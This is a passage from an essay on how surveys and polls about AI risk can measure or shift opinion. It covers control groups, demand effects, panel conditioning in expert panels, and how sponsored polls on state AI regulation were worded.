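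Neither design shows whether an effect came from the question about extinction or from being contacted at all. Ruth may have started thinking about AI risk because a research institute paid her $50, sent four reminders and treated her opinion as important. A placebo topic separates these causes. The control group gets a survey of the same length, from the same sender and for the same money, on an unrelated subject such as peer review at AI conferences. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) reviews health trials that did this, including one that asked its control group about six kinds of purchase and another that compared questions about healthy eating with questions about using the internet. In a study of AI risk, the placebo topic has to be dull, because a survey about AI and jobs might well remind people of more serious risks.

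In all these designs, the July answers still go to the organisation that asked in January. If Ruth gave a higher number because of the institute's name, she may do it again. To isolate demand characteristics, a different organisation should do the follow-up weeks or months later, without mentioning the earlier study in the invitation. If only the original team finds an increase, the cause is probably politeness or a wish to look consistent, whereas an increase that both organisations find is probably a change of belief.

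The researchers should randomly assign each expert to a follow-up by either the original team or an outsider. If the original team asked everyone in July and the outsider asked everyone in October, a drop between the two could just mean that the effect had faded. The researchers also need permission to link the two sets of answers, which they can get at the start with a general sentence about sharing data with other researchers. The outsider's reputation could influence the answers, so a university department with no known position on AI would be a better choice than a company or campaign group.

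### Testing an argument as well as a question

Studies of persuasion usually ask for an estimate before and after an argument, as the Harvard event did. The psychologist Richard Solomon pointed out in 1949 that the first test can change how people respond to what follows. Someone who has just written "5%" may listen more attentively to a lecture on AI risk, or may spend the lecture defending that estimate. Solomon's four-group design measures this effect by giving the first test to only half of the participants.

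| Group | Estimate beforehand | Hears the argument | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| B | Yes | No | 17% |
| C | No | Yes | 19% |
| D | No | No | 16% |

Among people who gave no estimate beforehand, the argument adds 3 points (C minus D). The early question adds 1 point by itself (B minus D). Among people who did give an estimate beforehand, the argument adds 7 points (A minus B), so the early question increases the argument's effect by 4 points. A study that ran only group A, whose members averaged 16% at the start, would report that the argument raised estimates by 8 points. For people who come across the argument in ordinary life, without a survey first, the right figure is 3.

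The Harvard study had only a group A, whose average rose by 6.4 points, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the talk, the first survey, or the combination of the two.

### How many experts a test needs

Experts' estimates of extinction vary so much that small studies can easily miss a real effect. The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

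where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their answers and δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (in a two-sided test, which allows for a rise or a fall), and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of size δ.

Answers to the ESPAI's extinction questions have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so a study needs about 332 people per group (2 × 23² × 2.8² / 5²) to detect a 5-point shift in the mean. A repeat of Gates's project that randomly divided a similar number of researchers into two groups of 48 could reliably detect only shifts of about 13 points or more. With a typical mean of 16%, an interview would have to raise the average to nearly 30% for such a study to be likely to detect the change. A result of "no significant difference"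 would be almost useless, because the margin of error would be about 9 points either way.

Solomon's design needs more respondents. Measuring how much the early question changes the argument's effect means subtracting one difference from another, so the estimate carries the random variation of four averages instead of two. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 664 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,660 in total. That is nearly as many as answered the 2023 ESPAI, and a change that large would be surprising.

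Researchers need far fewer people if they can adjust for each person's first estimate. If first and second estimates have a correlation of 0.8, they need only 36% as many, or about 120 per group instead of 332. But this requires a first estimate from everyone, and the control group can't give one without being asked. The researchers could instead adjust for information they don't have to ask for, such as a person's field, career stage or public statements about AI, but it would predict the answers less well.

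The mean is also insensitive to changes among people with low estimates. The ESPAI's median was 5%, so at most half of the respondents were below it. If all of them doubled their estimates, the mean would rise by less than 2.5 points, and a study with 332 people per group would probably be too small to detect it. Researchers interested in such changes should compare the logarithms of the answers, or the share of people above some threshold, and state their choice before they see the data. Otherwise they can try several measures and report whichever one shows an effect.

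### Does answering a question change what people do?

The first study of the question-behaviour effect found a large effect, but estimates have shrunk since. According to *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), Sherman first demonstrated it in 1980 by asking some people to predict whether they would do something socially approved. Of these people, 31% later did it, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction. For socially disapproved behaviour, the figures were 40% among those who had made a prediction and 68% among those who had not.

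Three reviews have since pooled many studies. They report the effect in standard deviations, which are hard to picture, so the table converts each result into percentages.

| Review | Tests | Average effect | If 50% would act without being asked | If 2% would act without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 | 0.24 | 61% | 3.1% |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 | 0.14 | 56% | 2.6% |
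| Miles and colleagues | 43 | 0.06 | 53% | 2.2% |

The reviews covered different studies, so the decline down the table is not just a correction of the same estimate. Wood and colleagues looked at published tests of asking people about their intentions and predictions. Wilding and colleagues added unpublished studies and other kinds of question, and found smaller effects in studies with more careful controls. Miles and colleagues covered only randomised trials with health-related outcomes, involving about 104,000 people.

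The health trials also show signs of publication bias, meaning studies that found an effect were more likely to be published. Researchers registered protocols in advance for six of the 43 trials, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result or choose a flattering measure afterwards. Those six had an average effect of −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the other 37 averaged 0.09.

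This doesn't quite prove that there is no effect. One registered trial, on screening for bowel cancer, supplied two thirds of the people in the six trials, and a null result for screening might not hold for other behaviour. When Miles and colleagues instead sorted the trials by their general risk of bias, those with a lower risk showed slightly larger effects than those with a higher risk (0.07 against 0.03), the opposite of what Wilding and colleagues found. Still, the best guess for the average effect of asking people about their health is between 0 and 0.1.

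The effect varied widely around the average. Students changed more (0.14) than other people (0.05), and the two small trials on flossing averaged 0.50 while the eight on alcohol averaged 0.03. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviour that was easy and socially desirable. In some of the studies they describe, people who disliked the behaviour did less of it after being asked about it, perhaps because the question reminded them of their objections. If the same thing happened with AI, a survey about extinction could make worried people more active and sceptics more dismissive without changing the average.

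### Why voting and flossing are poor guides

Voting takes an hour, most people approve of it, and there is a deadline. Many people who don't vote had meant to, so a question the day before can work as a reminder. In an experiment that Wilding and colleagues cite, students who had to say whether they intended to vote in the next day's election were more likely to vote. Health checks and vaccinations are similar.

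Ruth has no such intention, so a question can't remind her of it. To switch from speech recognition to AI safety, she would need to learn a new literature and find new collaborators, and she would probably need a funder and a tolerant head of department. Some of her colleagues would admire the decision and others would think it silly. The reviews found the largest effects on behaviour that is easy and approved of, so the effect on her choice of work is probably smaller.

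Asking might have a larger effect in surveys about AI risk than in surveys about elections. Many AI researchers haven't heard the arguments about extinction, so the survey may give them new information, whereas everybody knows about elections. Some AI researchers are also doctoral students, who choose new topics more often than professors do, so a survey may be more likely to influence their choices.

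A small effect could also matter more here than in health. Little changes if a questionnaire persuades one extra person in a hundred to floss, but if it persuades one in a hundred of several thousand AI researchers to change fields, several dozen people move, which is a lot for a small field. Anyone who wants to recruit researchers might find that worth paying for a survey, yet a study of ordinary size would not detect the effect.

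The kind of question probably matters as well. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers ran an experiment with more than 280,000 registered voters. Phoning people to ask whether they expected to vote had no detectable effect on turnout, but turnout rose when callers also asked when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. By analogy, asking Ruth for the probability of extinction by 2100 should have little effect on her career, but asking which safety problem she would work on first, and with whom, helps her make a plan.

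### What a direct test would look like

No published study seems to have tested whether asking AI researchers about extinction changes what they work on. A good test would include a placebo topic and measure outcomes without relying on self-reports. The organisers would invite several thousand authors to take a general survey and randomly assign everyone who opened it to one of three groups. One group would answer questions about extinction, another would say how likely they were to work on AI safety in the next two years, and a placebo group would answer questions about peer review. Assigning people after they open the survey keeps non-response from diluting the estimated effect, provided that few of them leave when they see the questions.

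The organisers would then have no further contact with the researchers. Two years later, people who didn't know which version each researcher had received would look up each researcher's papers, job and grants and record whether any concerned AI safety. Politeness couldn't affect the results, because the researchers wouldn't be asked anything. By contrast, the 12 of Gates's interviewees who reported new actions were replying to an email from the person who had interviewed them.

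Few researchers change fields, so the test needs a large sample. Suppose 2% of researchers would publish something on AI safety within two years anyway. An effect as big as the one in Wood and colleagues' review would raise this to 3.1%, and detecting the difference would take about 3,500 people per survey version. Detecting an effect the size of Wilding and colleagues' estimate would take about 11,000 per version, and Miles and colleagues' would take about 64,000, which is more than the ESPAI's whole mailing list. If the ESPAI's 2,778 respondents had been split evenly between two versions, the study could have reliably detected only an increase from 2% to about 3.8% or more.

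A smaller study could measure something more common. The survey could end with links to five reading lists, one of them on AI safety, and record who clicks on each. That would need far fewer people, but a click is a much weaker sign than a paper, and it happens while the survey is still fresh in the respondent's mind. Recording who joins a mailing list or registers for a workshop some months later would be a reasonable compromise. The organisers could also use the same three versions in several yearly rounds and combine the results, if they registered that plan at the outset.

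### Telling respondents what the asker expects

A survey can't remove every cue about what its organisers hope for, as Orne accepted, but researchers can measure how much such cues can change the answers. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed a method in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). They told some participants that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that the researchers expected them to do less. If these deliberate hints are at least as strong as the study's accidental cues, the average answer people would give without any cues lies between the two groups' averages.

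In experiments with about 19,000 participants on eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or taking a risky bet, the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers were much blunter and said participants would be doing them a favour by choosing more or less, the gap was about 0.6.

On the ESPAI's extinction question, those gaps would be about 3 points and 14 points. This conversion is rough, because most of the tasks involved small sums of money and the participants weren't experts. But it suggests that a mild hint could move the mean about as much as changing the wording from "future AI advances" to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" did, and that heavy pressure could nearly double the mean.

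In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political science experiments online with over 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results. Even offering people money to answer in line with the hypothesis had inconsistent effects. Most participants seemed unable to work out how to help the researchers, or uninterested in doing so.

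The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether hints change the difference between two versions of a survey, while de Quidt and colleagues tested whether hints change the answers themselves. If every respondent adds 3 points to please the organisers, the ESPAI's comparison of wordings is unaffected, but the headline estimate is 3 points too high. Mummolo and Peterson's results are reassuring about split-sample experiments but are little evidence that the median of 5% is right. It is also much easier to guess how to please someone who asks for the probability of extinction than to guess which of two news stories is meant to change one's opinion of a policy.

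A survey of AI experts could add two small groups. One would read "We expect that researchers who see this question will give higher probabilities than they usually would", and the other would read the same sentence with "lower" instead of "higher". The organisers can't honestly believe both, but if one member of the team is worried and another is sceptical, each could sign the message they agree with.

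Bounds estimated from these hints in an online experiment would probably be too narrow for a conversation. An expert on a video call with someone who believes in the danger, or in an audience that has come to hear an advocate, faces more pressure than a sentence on a web page can create. Experts also have reputations to protect, which could make them resist a hint or follow it more carefully than an anonymous participant would, but nobody seems to have measured which.

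### Asking the same experts again

The ESPAI draws up a new list of authors for each round, which mostly protects it from panel conditioning, though someone who publishes every year can end up on every list. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also notes that the 2022 round matched some respondents to answers they had given in 2016. With new lists, however, the people surveyed change as well as their opinions. The list covered two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, so part of any difference between those rounds could come from who was on it.

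LEAP surveys the same people each time, and the organisers plan to repeat some questions every year. This shows who changed their mind, which the ESPAI mostly can't do, but the earlier surveys may influence later answers.

The most thorough tests of whether asking changes anything come from general opinion polling. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) examined a panel of over 13,000 Americans who take about two surveys a month. After a survey about the news in November 2019, Pew randomly chose 1,000 members to get no more questions on the subject until the following August. It invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August, Pew surveyed both groups again, along with newly recruited members.

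Pew had worried that the questions would make people follow the news more closely, but found no sign of this. In the heavily surveyed group, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of the people who had been left alone. Pew thinks the heavily surveyed group answered more honestly, because people who trust the pollster feel less need to sound like good citizens, but it allows that they may just have been tired. It also compared people who had joined in different years, and the only sign of a possible effect was in voter registration. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits were registered, compared with 82% of those who had joined in 2014. Official records showed no change in whether members voted.

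Pew concluded that conditioning isn't a serious problem for its panel, but that is less reassuring for anyone who wants to measure change. A gap of 7 percentage points between two randomly chosen groups is large, even if the lower answer is more honest. If the same thing happened in a panel of AI experts, their estimates could drift for a year while their beliefs stayed the same. Pew's surveys also cover many subjects, so its members rarely think about one topic for long, while LEAP surveys its members about AI roughly every month.

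An earlier attempt to follow AI researchers shows how hard it is to interpret a change without a proper comparison group. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey that began the ESPAI series. They could match the answers of 49 of them across the two surveys. This group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave 2060.

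The two groups answered different questions, so the large difference between their forecasts may not be an effect of having taken part before. The returning group forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The new group forecast when machines would outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which should happen sooner. With only 49 people, even the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. Giving some of the new group the 2016 definition would have made the study a direct test of conditioning, though a weak one.

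### What LEAP's first update can tell us

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of LEAP's eighth survey as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The title is slightly misleading, because the question the survey repeated from the first one, nine months earlier, was about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The survey also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive. For the 2040 question, members assigned probabilities to levels on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century") and the rise of humans is at level 10.

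| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change | Typical time spent on each of the first three surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 90 minutes |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 44 minutes |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 29 minutes |

The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but the institute compared the same people's answers both times, so the increase can't have come from dropouts. Most people changed their forecasts very little. About three quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

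The obvious explanation for the rise is progress in AI. Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute closed its fourth survey, for example, new models exceeded the panel's forecasts on a programming test. People who follow AI and are repeatedly surprised by how fast it improves should raise their estimates of its impact.

Between the two rounds, panel members received six other surveys on subjects such as scientific discovery, robotics and security. At the pace of the first three, an expert who completed them all would have spent over four hours reading background material about AI and writing down reasons for forecasts. The groups that spent longer on each survey also changed more. With only three groups, this ordering would arise by chance one time in six, and superforecasters may be better at updating on news. They also started lower than the experts and so had more room to rise. Still,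 panel conditioning would produce this pattern, and the June report includes no comparison that could rule it out.

New members would provide a comparison group. The experienced experts' average answer to the impact question rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. If people joining in April 2026 had also averaged 8.06, the whole rise would look like a response to the news. If they had averaged 7.86, it would look like an effect of being on the panel. An average of 8.00 would suggest that news caused about 0.14 of the rise and being on the panel about 0.06.

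This works only if the new members resemble the old ones. The people who were still answering in 2026 had stayed through eight surveys, so they were probably more interested in AI than the average recruit. Weighting by age and profession corrects for only part of this. The best solution would have been for LEAP to recruit everyone in 2025 and randomly choose some of them to take their first survey a year later. The organisers could still do this with the next group of recruits.

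Sample size is a problem here too. If the experts' answers to the impact question have a standard deviation of one level, the organisers would need about 390 new members and 390 old ones to detect a difference of 0.20 levels. LEAP had 339 experts across its first three surveys. It could gain statistical power by pooling many questions, or it could use the 1,400-member public panel to test whether repeated surveys have any effect at all.

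### Changes in the questions themselves

Forecasts can change when the material shown with a question changes, even if the forecasters and their experience are the same. LEAP shows its members recent data before they answer. In 2025, it told them that generative AI assisted with about 2% of American working hours, and the median expert then forecast 18% by 2030. A newer version of the study behind the 2% gives a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. If LEAP repeats the question with the new figure, forecasts may rise because members start from a higher number, whatever they think of AI's progress in the meantime. The organisers could show a random half of the panel the old figure, with a note that a revised one exists, but it would be odd to withhold better data from forecasters. A simpler check is to ask non-members for the same forecast with each of the two figures.

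According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP's organisers have tested framing effects by varying the order of options within questions and the default values in the interactive charts where members enter their forecasts. They promised to publish the results in a later report and planned further experiments on wording and question order. The summaries of the eighth and ninth surveys don't include any results from these tests.

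Research on other forecasts suggests what they might find. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, people predicted the outcomes of three studies in development economics, and the researchers randomly varied the reference values, the units, the slider's bounds, and whether people used a slider or typed a number. Most of these changes made little difference, but people with wider sliders gave higher forecasts. LEAP members can drag points up and down on a chart, so the chart's height could similarly influence their forecasts.

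The ninth survey raises another question about order. It opened in May 2026, eight days after the eighth closed, and asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's figure for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The same experts seem to have answered for both scenarios. Anyone who sees the two side by side can tell that the answers are supposed to differ, so part of the fivefold gap may be a demand effect. Giving each scenario to a different half of the panel would show how much.

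The institute planned to devote the tenth survey to AI's benefits. After a month on catastrophes and a month on benefits, members' next answers to the impact question may depend on which subject came last. Reversing the order for a randomly chosen half of the panel would test this at almost no extra expense.

LEAP also plans to show members how accurate their past forecasts were and test whether this improves later ones. This feedback is worthwhile, and it is meant to change their answers. A member who learns that she underestimated AI on eight of ten questions will probably raise her other forecasts, including those for 2040 and 2100, which nobody can score yet. If everyone gets feedback at once, the panel's average may jump, and outsiders will take the jump as news about AI. Withholding the scores from a random third of members for a year would let the organisers estimate how much of the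 jump came from the feedback.

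## Telling measurement from advocacy and using the answers

Even when a published survey has no control group, readers can judge whether its organisers set out to record opinions or to change them, because most of the evidence is in the questionnaire, the report and the press release. Readers can catch most problems by asking five questions.

One sign of advocacy is that the organisers counted a change of belief as a success. Gates's team did this when it treated "have you changed your mind?" as a test of whether a conversation had worked. A study becomes advocacy when only one direction of change counts, so paying people to persuade each other doesn't by itself make it advocacy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so a sceptic could earn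 as much by lowering estimates as a worried expert could by raising them.

Even a careful survey can fail to give opposing arguments equal room. The 2023 ESPAI gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may follow people's instructions to the letter and still not do what they meant. It then asked whether this was an important problem, and 54% called it "very important" or "among the most important". The summary came with no reply from a critic, so the figure measures how researchers react to one side's case.

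Readers can check whether the researchers fixed their analysis before they saw the answers. Researchers can do this by preregistering, or publishing their analysis plan in advance, as Grace and colleagues did for the 2023 ESPAI. Otherwise they can pick whichever counting rule gives the headline they want, and Gates's transcripts showed how much the rule can matter.

Did the organisers publish every question wording and name the sponsor? titotal could spot that LEAP had confused votes with probabilities only because the question was public. Organisers can keep the sponsor's name from respondents until the end of the survey, but they have no good reason to hide it from readers.

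A survey looks more like measurement than advocacy if its publishers would also have released the opposite result. Outsiders can't know this, but it is reassuring when a survey series appears every year whatever it finds, or when a report includes results unwelcome to its sponsor.

### Push polls and message tests

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) defines a push poll narrowly, as political telemarketing disguised as research and meant to persuade large numbers of voters. The callers ask one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue, which they describe in uniformly negative or uniformly positive terms. They give no name or a false one and evade questions about the survey. They may call many thousands of people, because they want to reach voters and don't use the answers.

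Message testing is legitimate research that can sound similar. A campaign tests claims it might use in advertisements on a sample of voters, typically 400 to 1,500 people, to learn which ones work. The questions usually cover both sides or more than one candidate, and also ask for details such as age and education. Pollsters often keep the client's name from respondents to avoid bias. AAPOR accepts that these surveys may sound like campaign advertising, but judges them by the same standards as any other poll. It asks whether they contain false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents fairly and respectfully.

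By these definitions, no study described so far is a push poll. Gates spoke to 97 people for up to an hour each, under a real name, and published the results. But AAPOR's code also forbids conducting "other activities" under the guise of research, such as sales, fundraising and political campaigning. AAPOR (2017) condemned a Trump campaign web survey that ended by asking for donations. Recruiting scientists to a field is not one of the code's examples, but an interviewer who hides that aim is doing something similar.

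A message test misleads when someone publishes it as a picture of public opinion. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans online and reported that 69% expected superintelligent AI to be harmful. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that promotes technological innovation, objected that Blue Rose's last slide showed which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". Respondents had to choose between helping American workers and giving incentives to technology companies, though a policy could do both. They also read an advertisement saying AI was "projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years, far above mainstream estimates. A message test that includes such a claim fails AAPOR's standard even if everyone knows it is a message test.

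ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It accused Blue Rose of burying the finding that 44% were optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic, but Blue Rose published it. Someone can also be optimistic about AI in general and still expect superintelligent AI to do harm. ITIF dismissed the question about superintelligence as science fiction, though several companies say they intend to build such systems.

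### Two polls, one policy, opposite headlines

In November 2025, the US Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. TechNet, a network of technology executives, commissioned a poll of 1,978 registered voters, and its *New Poll* (2025) announced that 75% wanted a single national policy. That same month, the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against blocking state laws, commissioned a poll from YouGov. The headline of its *Poll* was that Americans rejected blocking state laws by three to one. The AI Policy Institute asked about the same issue seven months later, and its wording shows how polls of the same public could produce both headlines.

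| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy, or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states (before the arguments) |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Congress adding a provision to a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | States may regulate; states may regulate until Congress passes a law; states may not regulate | 20%, 50%, 16% (14% unsure) |

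In the June poll, half of the voters wanted states to regulate until Congress acts. Adding the 16% who would bar states altogether gives 66% who favour federal rules in the end, close to TechNet's 71%. Adding instead the 20% who would leave it to the states gives 70% who want states to be free to act now, which fits the Institute for Family Studies' result. Each sponsor offered a choice that pushed this middle group to its own side. The Institute for Family Studies also mentioned a military spending bill, and some respondents may have objected to that more than to the policy.

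TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) includes the whole questionnaire, so readers can see how the survey got from 71% to 75%. Between the two measurements, each person answered 12 questions, nearly all about the drawbacks of state laws, such as "Fragmented state regulations around AI would weaken America's ability to compete with foreign nations". One question mentioned that some people think federal regulation is too slow and states should lead, but it asked only how worried the respondent was about startups. Respondents were then told that people sometimes change their minds over the course of a survey, and were asked to make the original choice again "after learning more".

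This is the before-and-after design of the Harvard event, with a more obvious hint that a change would be welcome. A neutral reader should conclude that a dozen questions, most of them one-sided, moved opinion by only 4 points. The first figure isn't a clean baseline either, because respondents had already answered questions about China winning the AI race and about the value of a national standard. Elsewhere, TechNet asked half the sample whether "individual states" should be able to control AI development for the whole country and the other half about "large states like California or Texas". Comparing phrases this way is typical of message testing.

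TechNet's summary also changed the meaning of one result. It said 68% thought state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI, but respondents had agreed with a statement about "national security standards", which few people would expect local governments to set.

### A better poll by a campaigning institute

The AI Policy Institute is open about its aims in some places. Its *New Polling* (2026) says that the institute educates people about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI" and has a sister organisation that does advocacy. But *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, describes the institute's work only as "independent research and polling".

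The AI Policy Institute's survey is better than most. Many of its questions give the cases for and against a policy in similar detail, and *AI Toplines* (2026) prints every question. The institute also showed that answers depend on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban new ones from their community, compared with 38% when it was data centres with safety rules. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking, so the finding of majority support is much more reliable than any single percentage.

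The figure on the report's cover, the 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" for powerful AI, comes from one of three questions that gave only one side. Another asked respondents whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. Someone who thinks the risk is small but doesn't mind Congress looking into it can't answer accurately. Agreement with the three one-sided statements ranged from 82% to 86%. Where the institute gave both sides of a policy, support ranged from 55% to 71%. The policies also differed, so acquiescence bias probably explains only part of the gap.

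Question order may also have affected the answers. The institute asked 13 questions on AI policy, many of which mentioned dangers such as bioweapons, before it asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI. It reported that 56% were concerned and 18% excited. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an independent poll, also found more concern than excitement, so the institute is probably right that concern is more common, but it could have removed the doubt about question order by asking this question first.

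The methods section describes split-sample experiments, but the published questionnaire marks only two questions as answered by only some people, and neither is about AI. If everyone saw every version of a question, people may have answered later versions to be consistent with earlier ones. The institute also cites a 2023 check in which YouGov asked the same questions and got similar results. That is good evidence about the sample, but a leading question will skew the answers in both polls. According to one chart's title, at least 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure tested, but another chart in the report puts support for government-led safety standards at 61%.

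The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, ran a similarly mixed poll of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It asked respondents to rate benefits as well as risks, and 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while no more than 64% thought any one risk was a good reason not to. Respondents also read that many researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI "potentially within months or even weeks", and the institute reported that few respondents came to believe it.

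Its public summary was more selective. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) leads with the 64% who said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, if at all, and concludes that there is "a clear mandate". It lists support for heavy regulation, rules like those on medicines, and an immediate pause, but omits regulating AI like software, which ranked third, ahead of the pause.

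### The studies side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main studies. The last column gives a result that an advocate for one side would have been tempted to leave out.

| Study | Change of belief counted as success? | Arguments shown | Analysis fixed in advance? | What the organisers disclosed | Awkward result they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | No | Two, without replies | Yes | Wordings, data, funder | Fewer high estimates of catastrophe than in 2022 |
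| UCL survey | No | None | No, the coders' categories came from the answers | Sampling and coding, but no comparison with non-respondents | 54% saw more benefits than risks |
| LEAP | No | Recent data | Partly, through its scoring rule | Wordings, and a public correction | An AI system soon reached the experts' forecast for 2030 |
| XPT | Only if forecasts improved | Both sides, by participants | Partly, through its prizes | Participants' backgrounds | Four months of argument changed little |
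| Adversarial collaboration | No | Debate for both sides, readings for one | Unclear | Funder, and its part in recruiting | Little convergence |
| Delphi study | No | The panel's own reasons | Unclear | Data | Several experts misunderstood a question |
| Gates's interviews | Yes | Mostly for concern | No, questions changed | Transcripts and a list of flaws | 58 of 95 rejected the alignment argument at some point |
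| *Big Picture AI Safety* | No | None | No, questions changed | That some answers were guesses | Only 7 of 17 accepted the takeover story to some degree |
| Harvard event | Yes, for the speaker | A speaker, with objections from a moderator | Unclear | The speaker's part in the study | Experts' average fell |
| Field's survey | No | Three warnings, no reply | Unclear | How he recruited | The texts had no clear effect |
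| TechNet poll | Yes | Nearly all for one side | Unclear | Full questionnaire | 71% before the arguments |
| AI Policy Institute poll | No | Mostly both sides | Unclear | Full questionnaire | Support for a data-centre ban fell to 38% |
| Future of Life Institute poll | No | Benefits and risks | Unclear | Descriptions shown to respondents | 83% saw curing diseases as a good reason to build expert-level AI |

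Advocates can produce sound measurements. Gates hoped to interest researchers in safety work, but still published enough for others to recalculate every headline result. The Institute for Family Studies opposes blocking state AI laws, but its *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes an attempt to write neutral questions, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. These complaints don't prove the wording was fair, but they would be unlikely if the questionnaire had been written to produce alarm.

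Organisations that aren't campaigning can also measure badly. LEAP's organisers had no stake in how likely rapid progress was, yet they reported a vote share of 23% as its probability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a mistake in a forecasting survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. The survey asked how much annualised revenue OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have by the end of the year, and gave their current total as $4.7 billion. That total used an outdated August figure for OpenAI, and the true total was about $6.4 billion.

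The median forecast was $16 billion, about 3.4 times the outdated figure on the page. If forecasters were multiplying that figure, the correct one would have led them to forecast about $22 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure may explain about 40% of the error, though nobody had intended to lower the forecasts.

### Trends with a fixed wording

A question that pushes answers too high or too low can still measure change if its wording stays the same and it distorts answers by the same amount each time. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high will still correctly show a loss of three kilos. The ESPAI has asked its two questions about human-level machines in nearly the same words since 2016, and the table shows the combined forecasts.

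| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| 10% chance for every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance for every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

Between 2022 and 2023, all four dates moved earlier. The 50% date moved forward by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations, but both wordings cut the remaining time by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations. One would expect this if the wording multiplies people's estimates by a roughly constant factor. Researchers really do seem to have shortened their forecasts by about a third in 14 months, even though nobody knows which of the two dates to believe.

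The earlier period supports no such conclusion. From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date moved a year earlier for tasks and 26 years later for occupations, and only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016. A reader who saw only one of the wordings would have reported either stability or growing doubt, depending on which one it was. When answers to two fixed wordings move in opposite directions, the safest conclusion is that the survey didn't detect a change.

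The change of sample in 2023 is the main threat to the comparison. Grace and colleagues checked it by looking separately at respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences on the 2022 list, and found that their opinions were very similar to everyone else's. But the forecasts for specific achievements moved much less than the general ones. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

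Estimates of extinction changed little over the same period. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% for extinction from AI advances and from 20.5% to 19.4% for loss of control, while the medians stayed at 5% and 10%. But when people divided 100% among five outcomes, the share who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. None of these wordings would have supported a headline about rising fear among AI researchers in the year of ChatGPT.

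Opinion polls can follow the same rule. In March 2026, Quinnipiac repeated questions from April 2025 and found that the number of Americans who saw AI doing more harm than good in their daily lives had grown. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the results from February–March and June–July 2026 one above the other, under the exact question, which makes it hard to change the wording without readers noticing.

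### Counting independent opinions

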